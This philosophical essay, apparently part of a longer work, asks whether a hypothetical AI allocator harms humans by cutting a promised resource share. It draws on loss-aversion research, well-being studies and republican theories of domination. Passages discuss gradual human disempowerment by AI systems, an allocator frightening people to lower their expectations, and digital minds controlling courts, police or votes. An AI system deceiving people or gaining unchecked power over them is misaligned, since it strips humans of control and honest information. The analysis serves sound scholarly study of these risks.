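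In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), Kőszegi and Rabin propose that people judge gains and losses against what they recently expected, rather than what they already have. Under this proposal, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 experiences a loss, even if she earned less last year. A rise from 100 units to 500 is likewise a loss for people who expected more than 500. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never expected to go, although neither has lost anything she owned.

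In their model, a person's total utility is m(c) plus a gain-loss term. Here c is what she receives and m(c), called consumption utility, is what it is worth to her regardless of her expectations. If r is what she expected, the gain-loss term is:

- η × (m(c) − m(r)) if she receives more than she expected
- −ηλ × (m(r) − m(c)) if she receives less

The number η is the weight of gains relative to consumption utility, and λ is above 1, so losses count for more than gains of the same size.

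Suppose m is the base-10 logarithm of holdings, so that every tenfold increase adds 1. Treating humans as a single person gives these results:

| Humans receive | Humans expected | Utility if ηλ is 1 | Utility if ηλ is 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 150 | 150 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 2.10 | 1.49 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 3.30 | 3.30 |

If ηλ is 1, humans are slightly better off with a disappointing 500 units than with the 100 they used to have and expected to keep. If ηλ is 2, they are considerably worse off. The two situations are equally good when ηλ is about 1.16, so whether disappointment outweighs a fivefold gain depends on how strong loss aversion is.

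At the higher value of ηλ, 2, the model implies that a disappointed population with 500 units is only as well off as one that expected 31 units and got them, even though an adequate life for all humans takes 80. This might describe how people feel on the day the allocator drops the plan, but it is implausible as a description of their well-being over the next thirty years.

The calculation may also overstate the loss. It uses a simplified version of the model, in which the gain-loss term is proportional to the difference in consumption utility. In the full version, each further step away from the reference point matters less, so a very large shortfall hurts less than the table suggests. Koszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, add that consumption utility can dominate when the stakes are large.

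People may also have doubted the plan. When someone is unsure what to expect, the model compares the outcome with each possibility and averages the results. Suppose η is 1, λ is 2, and humans thought they were equally likely to get 2,000 units or 50. Receiving 500 is then a disappointment compared with 2,000 and a relief compared with 50, and their utility is 2.60, almost as high as if they had expected 500.

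### How people feel at the time

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose repeatedly between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, they rated their current happiness. Over 150 choices, their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their average happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change that could easily be due to chance.

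Happiness depended on recent guaranteed payments, on how much people expected from the gambles they chose, and on prediction errors, the differences between what the gambles paid and what people expected. A model with these three factors explained about 47 percent of the variation in a typical participant's happiness ratings. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in a phone game with 18,420 players, whose scores rose on average while their happiness did not. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, mostly confirmed these results.

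Expectations can also make people happier before the outcome arrives. In one version of the experiment, choosing a promising gamble raised people's happiness even when they never learned the outcome. Humans who believed the allocator's plan might similarly have spent years enjoying the prospect of 2,000 units, and any total of the plan's effects on their happiness should include that enjoyment. But in the experiments, a pound of prediction error affected happiness more than a pound of expectation did.

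*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) qualifies the earlier result. Participants had to learn the probability of a reward, which was unrelated to its size. Their happiness depended on surprises about whether the reward came, which helped them learn, and not on surprises about its size, which didn't. If the same holds outside the laboratory, the number of units lost might bother humans less than discovering that the allocator breaks its promises.

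#### Silver and bronze medals

Olympic medalists care much more about their results than people playing for a few pounds do. In *When less is more*, Medvec, Madey and Gilovich (1995) had students watch television footage of the 1992 Summer Olympics and judge how happy the athletes looked. Bronze medalists tended to look happier than silver medalists. The researchers proposed that silver medalists think about how they nearly won gold, while bronze medalists think about how they nearly missed out on a medal. They found no significant effect of *Sports Illustrated*'s predictions on how happy the athletes looked.

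McGraw, Mellers and Tetlock (2005), in *Expectations and emotions of Olympic athletes*, repeated the exercise with 90 clips from the 2000 Summer Olympics and did find an effect of expectations. Bronze medalists whom *Sports Illustrated* had not expected to win a medal looked happier than silver medalists it had expected to win gold. But the actual result accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in how happy athletes looked, while the difference between the result and the prediction accounted for only 5 percent. Silver medalists as a group looked slightly happier than bronze medalists, at 6.6 against 6.3 on a 10-point scale, but that difference is too small to mean much with only 20 clips of silver medalists and 12 of bronze.

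A larger study supports both explanations. *Counterfactual Thinking and Facial Expressions Among Olympic Medalists*, by Hedgcock, Luangrath and Webster, used software to read expressions in medal-ceremony photographs from 2000 to 2016. According to *For many Olympic medalists silver stings more than bronze*, an article by two of the researchers, the sample included 413 athletes from 67 countries, and the bronze medalists looked happier on average than the silver medalists. The photographs are evidence about only a few minutes of the athletes' lives, and a silver medalist who scowls on the podium may be glad of the medal a month later.

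### How satisfied people are with their lives

Life satisfaction surveys ask people to judge their lives as a whole, which makes them more relevant to a lasting change in income. In *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion*, Boyce, Wood and colleagues followed 28,723 Germans from 2001 to 2009 and compared each person's household income with the previous year's. After controlling for changes in health, employment and family, they found that multiplying income by about 2.7 was associated with a rise in life satisfaction of 0.05 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers differ), and dividing it by the same factor was associated with a fall of 0.11. Even the larger effect is only about a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

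Boyce and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure psychological distress in 20,570 people in Britain. Distress rose when income fell, but a rise in income had no significant effect once they controlled for other changes.

We can infer something about ηλ from these results if last year's income is the reference point. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, an unexpected gain raises total utility by 1 + η times the change in consumption utility, and an unexpected loss lowers it by 1 + ηλ times the change. If losses matter twice as much as gains overall, ηλ must equal 1 + 2η, which is above 1 for any positive η. Disappointment would then outweigh the fivefold gain in the standard case if η were above about 0.08.

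However, this inference equates a missed raise with a pay cut. A family whose income falls by half may have to sell its home, while a family that misses a raise can go on living as before. Some of the extra dissatisfaction after a loss probably comes from such disruption. Humans who never received the 2,000 units would avoid most of that disruption unless they had borrowed in expectation of them.

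De Neve, Ward and colleagues (2017), in *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth*, found a similar pattern for whole economies. They analysed answers from more than a million people in over 150 countries between 2005 and 2013. A 10 percent contraction was associated with a fall of 0.135 standard deviations in people's ratings of their lives, while 10 percent growth was associated with a rise of only 0.023, too small to distinguish from no effect. People also reported more stress and worry, and less happiness and enjoyment, when the economy shrank, but growth didn't have the opposite effects. Beja (2017), in *The asymmetric effects of macroeconomic performance on happiness*, found that a recession can affect happiness at least twice as much as growth does. But Beja used the Eurobarometer, a European opinion survey that De Neve and colleagues also analysed, so the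 two findings are not fully independent.

Higher unemployment explains part of the effect of recessions. A further result, about growth that is slower than usual, is more relevant to the standard case. De Neve and colleagues compared each year's growth with the country's average over the previous ten years and found that growth below the average lowered satisfaction more than growth above it raised satisfaction. As they point out, 2 percent growth may feel like a loss to people used to 5 percent. However, they inferred what people were used to from past growth and didn't ask anyone what they expected.

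#### Overestimating the future

Schwandt (2015), in *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Wellbeing*, used a German survey that asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they thought they would be in five years. Schwandt matched 132,609 of these forecasts, from 23,161 people, with the satisfaction they reported five years later. At age 21 people overestimated their future satisfaction by 9.8 percent, and at 68 they underestimated it by 4.5 percent.

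In many countries, life satisfaction falls from early adulthood to middle age and then rises again. Schwandt suggests that unmet expectations cause this pattern, because young people expect too much, are disappointed in middle age, and become more satisfied when they give up their high hopes in their late fifties. In Schwandt's mathematical model, a steady decline in optimism and a rise and fall in regret account for more than 95 percent of the age pattern. This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that lets regret rise and fall with age can easily reproduce a dip in middle age.

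Middle age might also be hard for reasons that people didn't foresee when they were young. Schwandt found that events such as divorce and job loss didn't explain the forecasting errors, but surveys don't record everything that makes life difficult. The forecasts were also about life satisfaction, not income, so someone could earn the salary she expected and still be disappointed by how little she enjoys it.

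### What people choose

Much of the evidence for loss aversion comes from choices. In one of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, a shopper who expects to buy a pair of shoes becomes attached to the idea of having them. If the price turns out to be higher than she hoped, she may pay it to avoid going home without them. With strong enough loss aversion, she would have been better off if the shop had never offered her the shoes.

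Experiments on choice have given mixed support to the model. In *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2019) argue that the results are mixed partly because researchers assumed everyone is loss averse. When Goette and colleagues allowed for people who aren't, the results of an experiment and an exact replication fitted the model's main predictions. If they are right, no single value of ηλ applies to all humans, and the same broken promise could leave some people worse off than before and others better off.

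Choices can also be a poor guide to feelings. Some psychologists think loss aversion is a mistake in prediction, because people expect losses to hurt more than they do and underestimate how well they will explain away a loss. Boyce and colleagues measured satisfaction after real losses, and their results count against the strongest version of this view. But humans might still campaign for years to restore the plan and then, after giving up, find that they are happy enough with 500 units.

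### How long disappointment lasts

In Rutledge and colleagues' experiment, a payment five choices ago had about 8 percent of the effect of the latest one, and after ten choices the effect had nearly vanished. The effect faded within minutes, and the sums were small. Boyce and colleagues measured changes from one year to the next, so we can't tell from their results how people feel ten years after losing income.

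How long disappointment lasts makes a large difference in the standard case. Suppose humans receive 500 units a year for thirty years, and ηλ is 2. Consumption utility is 0.70 a year higher than with 100 units, which adds up to about 21. Disappointment at full strength subtracts 1.20 a year, so it would have to last more than 17 years to cancel the gain. If it lost half its strength every year, it would subtract only about 2.4 in total.

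People might get used to the extra resources too. Psychologists use the term "hedonic treadmill" for people's tendency to adapt to lasting changes in their circumstances and return to roughly their usual level of happiness. If the enjoyment of 500 units and the disappointment about the other 1,500 faded at the same rate, the balance between them wouldn't change over time. De Neve and colleagues mention the economist Richard Easterlin's less cheerful suggestion that people's aspirations rise in good times but don't fall in bad ones.

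De Neve and colleagues found some evidence that gains can last. Life satisfaction tended to rise in European countries where output grew every year for five or ten years. The rise was less clear in countries where output grew overall but fell in some years. In the standard case, human holdings could grow by about 5.5 percent a year without falling, which is the more favourable pattern.

Disappointment may also return each time people's hopes rise again. If Schwandt's explanation is right, young adults stay disappointed for decades because they keep expecting more than they get. Politicians could keep humans disappointed in the same way by promising at every election to restore the 20 percent plan.

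### Disappointment on different theories of well-being

On a hedonist view, disappointment lowers well-being for as long as it feels bad, and the earlier pleasure of looking forward to 2,000 units raises it. A woman who dies the day before the allocator drops the plan has enjoyed her hopes and is never disappointed.

On preference theories, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, so their desires matter more than their expectations. In another of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, a patient expects a painful dental procedure and learns that she doesn't need it. Her expectation was wrong, but none of her desires is frustrated. Most humans would have liked 2,000 units even without the promise. The promise matters because it led them to want further things that depended on the money, such as early retirement or a particular school for their children. The woman who died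 before she could be disappointed may have wanted her grandchildren to live on the larger share, and on some preference theories her life went worse because they don't.

Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Disappointment matters less on these theories, though it still matters if enjoyment is on the list, or if people become so bitter that they lose friends or stop looking after their health. Otherwise, five times the resources will probably improve people's lives much more than disappointment worsens them.

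If disappointment lowers well-being, humans can complain of harm without showing that they were entitled to anything. If the allocator had never published its plan and humans had expected the 500 units they were going to get, their utility would have been 2.70. With the plan published, it is 1.49 when ηλ is 2. The counterfactual account therefore implies that publishing the plan harmed them. If the allocator would otherwise have carried out the plan, disappointment also makes dropping it more harmful. The missing resources alone lower utility by 0.60, but with disappointment the loss is 1.20 if ηλ is 1 and 1.81 if it is 2. Unlike the loss of resources, disappointment requires humans to have known about the plan.

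### Lowering expectations in advance

An allocator that wants to avoid disappointing humans can either give them more or persuade them to expect less, which takes fewer resources. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, in their model, a lower reference point makes a person happier with the same outcome. Suppose η is 1 and the allocator convinces humans that they will get only 50 units. When they receive 500, their utility is 3.70, higher than the 3.30 they would get from expecting 2,000 units and receiving them. An allocator that maximizes this utility therefore seems to have a reason to frighten people and then give them a quarter of what they could have had.

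This trick works less well on people who already believe in the plan, because hearing that they will get less is itself a disappointment. Kőszegi and Rabin think that someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 isn't coming will still experience a loss when it fails to arrive. Their later model, in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, treats changes in beliefs about the future as gains and losses in their own right. Suppose news about the future counts as much as news about the present, η is 1 and λ is 2. Lowering humans' expectations from 2,000 units to 50 then lowers their well-being by 3.20, and the later news that they will get 500 raises it by only 1.00. Telling them the truth at once would have lowered it by 1.20.

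The reply doesn't cover people who never had high expectations. The allocator could say nothing to the adults and teach every child that humans should expect 50 units. Nobody would have to give up any hopes, and in thirty years most young adults would be delighted with 500.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar problem with measuring welfare by happiness or satisfied desire. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen describes people who have lived with deprivation for so long that they take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems realistic. Elsewhere, Sen discusses a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. A government relying on these answers would have given medical priority to the men, even though widows in India were a particularly deprived group.

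An allocator that tried to maximize utility in Kőszegi and Rabin's model would make the same kind of mistake. Suppose two equally large groups share 1,000 units, and one expected 2,000 while the other expected 50. With η at 1 and λ at 2, an extra 1 percent of holdings is worth 1.5 times as much to the disappointed group as to the other. The allocator would therefore give 600 units to the group that expected more and 400 to the group that had learned to expect little.

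Jon Elster, a social theorist, calls preferences adaptive when people unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasts this with deliberately shaping one's desires, as a Stoic might. Someone who decides after careful thought that she prefers free time to wealth hasn't been fooled, and nobody should dismiss her contentment with 500 units.

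Elster also asks whether the Industrial Revolution would have been bad if people's wants had grown faster than their incomes and left them more frustrated. A utilitarian who measured welfare by satisfied wants would have to say yes. Elster resists this conclusion for cases where people had been content earlier only because they were resigned to their lot. The same doubt applies to the standard case, where humans with an expected 100 units may have been content only because they couldn't imagine having more. Their 2.00 could therefore overstate how well off they were.

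The objection from manipulation does not show that disappointment is harmless. A thief who anaesthetises someone before stealing their kidney spares them pain during the operation, but that doesn't make pain or the loss of a kidney harmless. Similarly, an allocator that lowers expectations spares humans disappointment but still leaves them without the 1,500 units. Anyone who thinks this wrongs humans must object to their lacking the units or to their being deceived.

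An honest warning is different. If the allocator really can give only 500 units, announcing this early spares people years of false hope and lets them plan. They lose the pleasure of looking forward to 2,000 units, but people often prefer to know even unwelcome truths about their future.

Dana, who was born after the allocator dropped the plan, grew up expecting 500 units and isn't disappointed. A preference theorist could try to show that she has a complaint by asking what she would want if she knew all her options. She might well want 2,000 units if she learned about the old plan, but she might also want 5,000 if she learned how large the economy was. Her informed preferences show that more resources would be better for her, but they don't single out the 2,000 her parents expected.

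## A smaller share as a loss of power

Dana isn't disappointed, but she could still object to how little power a 5 percent share gives humans. She might fear that someone will take the 500 units away later. She might object that humans no longer have much say in common decisions, even if their income is safe. Or she might object to depending on an allocator that could take everything, even if it never does. Each complaint needs different evidence, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

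### The risk of losing more later

Suppose humans with a 5 percent share are too weak to defend it, and each decade brings a 10 percent chance that someone permanently cuts their holdings from 500 units to 50. After one decade, their expected holdings are 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 50, or 455 units. The chance that they escape the cut for five decades is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so their expected holdings are then about 316 units.

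A comparison with a smaller economy shows what the share contributes. If the economy produces 2,500 units and humans again hold 500, their share is 20 percent. We assume that this stronger position lowers the risk to 2 percent a decade.

| Decades passed | Chance the cut has happened, at 10% a decade | Expected holdings at 10% a decade | Expected holdings at 2% a decade |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 455 | 491 |
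| 2 | 19% | 415 | 482 |
| 5 | 41% | 316 | 457 |
| 10 | 65% | 207 | 418 |

Humans have the same holdings in both economies today, but after fifty years those with the larger share can expect 141 units more. The averages also don't show how bad the cut would be. Humans need 80 units for adequate lives, and at the higher risk there is a 41 percent chance that they will have less than that after fifty years. If well-being rises with the logarithm of holdings, facing that risk is only as good as having 195 units for certain.

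If the cut comes, it harms people who were living on the 500 units. It is less clear that imposing the risk harms them if the cut never comes. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger, the gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. He has wronged her, but it is hard to say how he has made her life worse. Rabenberg's point that people want a chance of a benefit only for the sake of the benefit seems to apply to chances of loss too.

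But most risks leave people worse off before anyone knows the outcome. Banks may refuse long loans to people who could lose nine tenths of their income. If humans spend 40 units a year on protecting themselves, the risk has already made them 40 units worse off, which is a harm on the counterfactual account even if the cut never comes. An allocator deciding whether to impose the risk should also consider harm that may not happen. On the definition Richens and colleagues use, if the default is a secure 500 units, a 10 percent chance of losing 450 is an expected harm of 45.

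### How lost usefulness could become lost influence

The risk figures above are based on the assumption that a smaller share makes humans weaker. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to expect this. They use "relative disempowerment" for a future much like the standard case, in which humans stay wealthy in absolute terms but lose economic influence relative to AI systems. This could happen without any AI system plotting to take power.

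The argument starts with work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy. Businesses produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because someone needs their work. If AI systems do the work and people's income doesn't keep up with the rest of the economy, consumers have less influence over what businesses produce. Strikes also become less effective when an employer can replace the strikers with software.

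Governments also rely on citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and grant them political rights. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders. A government that taxes AI profits and uses AI systems for policing has less reason to listen to its citizens and less to fear from their protests.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. If AI systems produce and pass on most of culture, a harmful idea could keep spreading however badly it affected people.

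These losses can reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to protect workers. Redistribution would help with income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it shifts the burden onto the state. People who live on government payments have lost their economic leverage over the government and depend on it for their income.

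*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before AI systems replace workers outright, workers will compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work expresses values that people working alone wouldn't have chosen, important work could drift away from human values while humans still have jobs.

#### Oil states and other evidence

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are much richer than most countries. Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative disempowerment, since many of its citizens live comfortably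 but can't vote out their government.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so the loss of influence isn't automatic. This supports the recommendation in *Position* that governments pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But even oil states need human soldiers and police, so neither example shows what would happen in a state that didn't need them.

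*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions how far the process would go. It objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which voters, courts and unions could interrupt. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that competition will eventually displace those who hold back. Their argument is good when a single firm holds back, but weaker when a rule binds all firms.

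*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A low human share of resources in year 30 isn't enough to show that this has happened. Humans could also hold every seat in parliament and still be permanently disempowered, because formal authority can outlast effective influence.

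### Money and votes

The best-known evidence on wealth and policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. A change had about an 18 percent chance of being adopted when 20 percent of affluent Americans supported it, and about a 45 percent chance when 80 percent did. Once they controlled for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of the average citizen made almost no difference.

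Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90 percent of these proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income Americans got theirs 47 percent of the time, a much smaller advantage than the original result suggests. But people who get what they want only because richer people want it too don't have much influence of their own.

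We can't infer much from either result about an economy in which digital minds receive 95 percent of output. The affluent Americans in Gilens and Page's study were at the 90th percentile of income and could vote, donate and talk to politicians. Digital minds might be unable to do any of these things, or they might do all of them much better than those Americans could.

If digital minds had equal votes, a large digital majority could take control even without any difference in wealth. As a remedy, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Suppose a billion humans live alongside 49 billion digital minds, all copied from 500 million originals. Humans would have 2 percent of the votes if every mind had its own, but two thirds if all copies of the same original shared one.

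This rule would stop anyone from winning elections by making copies, but it would give each digital mind only about a hundredth of a vote. If the copies have since lived separate lives, they could reasonably ask why a human's vote counts a hundred times as much as theirs.

### The kindly master

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect humans. Humans might then be safe, but only because others wished them well. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome, safety of this kind is not enough for freedom.

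The tradition's standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only with his master's permission. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that one agent dominates another's choice by having the power to interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not they use that power. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. Domination matters most when it affects basic liberties, such as choosing where to live or whom to associate with. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

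An allocator that can cancel the 5 percent rule whenever it likes therefore dominates humans, even if its good character leads it to keep giving them 500 units forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that republicans deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination. Pettit makes an exception only for something inside the powerful agent that disables it, as a deep neurosis might.

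This exception could matter for an AI allocator. A kind master can change his mind, but developers might be able to build a system that cannot choose to take human holdings. On Pettit's view, the system might then have no power to take them. But anyone who could retrain it would have that power.

*Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* discusses the objection that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is possible. If so, a complaint about domination is just a complaint about risk. Pettit replies that people under a master have two reasons for concern: he might turn hostile, and they are in his power even if he doesn't. The objection is strongest when the chance of interference is practically zero, because it is then hard to see what a slave has to fear. But people rarely know that the chance is so low, and they may flatter a kind master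 just in case.

#### Why share is a poor measure

A small share doesn't always mean domination. The roughly 30,000 people of Åland, a mostly Swedish-speaking group of islands, make up about half a percent of Finland's population. They have their own parliament, and Finland can't change the law on their autonomy without its consent. By contrast, Ugandans of Asian descent owned much of the country's business in 1972, when Idi Amin expelled most of them within three months and the government took over their property.

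Wealth can help people defend themselves, but we can't infer from the size of the human share who is able to change it. Humans who own 60 percent of the economy could be at an allocator's mercy if it controls the courts and the police. Humans with 5 percent could be secure if nobody can change their allocation without their consent. A large human share could also belong to a few people who dominate everyone else.

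### Domination or inferiority?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with slavery. As Pettit reports, Kolodny argues that the republican view makes domination inescapable, because your neighbours could always join forces against you. A state can restrain them, but then the state dominates you. If the people as a whole can restrain the state, they can dominate you too.

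Pettit answers by distinguishing a group that could interfere with you from a group that might come to exist. A crowd has power over you only if its members know that others will back them. The people can also restrain a government without being able to persecute anyone. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but no rule enables them to attack cyclists together.

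The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a professor facing a class with a homeless person who enters an expensive restaurant. The students could drive the professor out together, but none has reason to think the rest would join in. The diners can count on support from each other and the staff. Digital minds that are copies of one another may be more like the diners, since each can predict what the others will do. A billion copies might therefore dominate humans without ever organizing.

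Kolodny (2025), *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, describes domination as an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns, protection from invasion and social hierarchy. Kolodny (2024), *The Pecking Order*, argues that neither a fair distribution of goods nor the protection of natural rights is enough to explain what is wrong with hierarchy. The review of *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2024) describes Kolodny's alternative as a claim against inferiority, a claim not to rank below others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard.

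This is a version of relational egalitarianism, the view that equality is mainly about how people stand towards one another. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people need enough resources to live as equals in a democratic society, and that inequalities above that level are much less troubling. T. M. Scanlon, in *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), objects to inequality when it gives some people unacceptable control over others' lives, humiliates those with less or makes political institutions unfair. On these views, a division of 500 to 9,500 may be acceptable unless it has such effects.

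Kolodny's account gives relative position a larger role than Pettit's does, because it holds that one person can be inferior to another by having less power over third parties. In an example Kolodny discusses, a cab driver passes a person of colour and picks up a white person further along the queue. The white passenger has no power to interfere with the other person, but can get the driver to stop. Similarly, if doctors and builders always serve digital minds first because digital minds pay more, humans have less power than digital minds, even though no digital mind can interfere with them.

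However, Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority. A citizen can't rank below a state, only below the people who run it. On this view, if an AI system that nobody ran decided whether humans ate, those humans would have no complaint of inferiority against it. They could still complain about what it might do to them, but the republican account seems to describe their situation better. It is unclear what Kolodny should say about a digital mind with moral status, which would be an individual but not a natural one.

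In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi (2025) defends Dorothea Gädeke's intermediate view that the ability to interfere counts as domination only if it rests on a lasting inequality of power built into society. On this view, a slave owner dominates you but a mugger who catches you alone does not. This avoids the result that everyone dominates everyone else. Kolodny replies that Gädeke's view is about hierarchy, since exposure to another's power is no longer what matters.

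### Is domination a harm?

On the counterfactual and temporal accounts, domination harms people only if it makes their lives go worse. According to hedonism, the kindly master's power doesn't harm a slave who is happy and never thinks about it. If independence is part of a good life, as some objective-list theories hold, losing it is a pro tanto harm. Perry's view that gains in wealth needn't cancel losses of autonomy explains why a fivefold rise in holdings may not make up for that loss. But many humans already depend on employers or governments they can't control, so some have less independence to lose than others.

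Dana has never been independent of the allocator, so she has no complaint on the temporal account. The non-identity problem again rules out a counterfactual complaint. She can still have a complaint on a non-comparative account if being under another's power is bad in itself, however much she owns. Unlike a claim to the missing 1,500 units, this complaint needn't weaken over generations.

Domination could also be a wrong without being a harm. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit say that freedom from domination is usually thought to be good for people's well-being, but that Kantian republicans such as Rainer Forst defend it on other grounds. Forst holds that people have a right to take part as equals in justifying the rules they live under. An allocator that makes the rules alone violates that right even if humans do well under them.

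### Guarantees that humans could enforce

A reliable guarantee of 500 units would answer the complaint about risk, whoever enforced it, but domination is harder to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frank Lovett, in his earlier work, held that public and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the powerful wrote them for their own benefit. On that view, an allocator could reduce its domination of humans by submitting the 5 percent rule to independent judges. Pettit also requires that those who live under the rules share control over them. Otherwise the allocator could change the rule next year.

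Equal votes alone wouldn't provide this control. Pettit notes that Kolodny's formal standard of equal influence allows a permanent minority to keep losing. Pettit's own test is whether people who lose a decision have good reason to think it was just tough luck, not a sign of ill will. Humans who lost every vote on their income to the same digital majority would have little reason to think so. They would need courts, rights of protest and perhaps a veto over changes to their allocation, like the one Åland has over changes to its autonomy.

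Åland could not defend its veto against the Finnish army. The veto works because Finnish officials, courts and voters respect it. If digital minds ran all the courts and police, a human veto would likewise depend on those minds respecting it. This would be safer than depending on one kind master, because many separate institutions would have to fail at once for the veto to be lost. But if copies of a single mind ran those institutions, they might well all fail at once.

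None of this would give humans much say over the other 9,500 units. They could have a secure income but no influence over which cities get built or whether there is a war. A veto over every decision would give them influence, but it would also let 2 percent of the population block everyone else.

Humans could try to avoid depending on digital minds by keeping a switch that cuts off power to the data centres, but every digital mind would then live by human permission. Shulman and Bostrom describe how owners might routinely delete obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones. A digital mind whose owner would never do this is in the same position as a slave with a kind master. Designing it to be content wouldn't free it, just as training a slave to love his master wouldn't free him.

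If digital minds could also cut off the human food supply, the two sides might be evenly matched. But the philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues that two equally skilled gunslingers dominate each other, because either can kill the other at will. Lovett has since dropped the requirement that domination involve unequal power. On this view, a balance of threats could protect the 500 units for centuries without freeing either side from domination. A court with human and digital judges, which neither side could dismiss alone, would come closer to what Pettit asks for.
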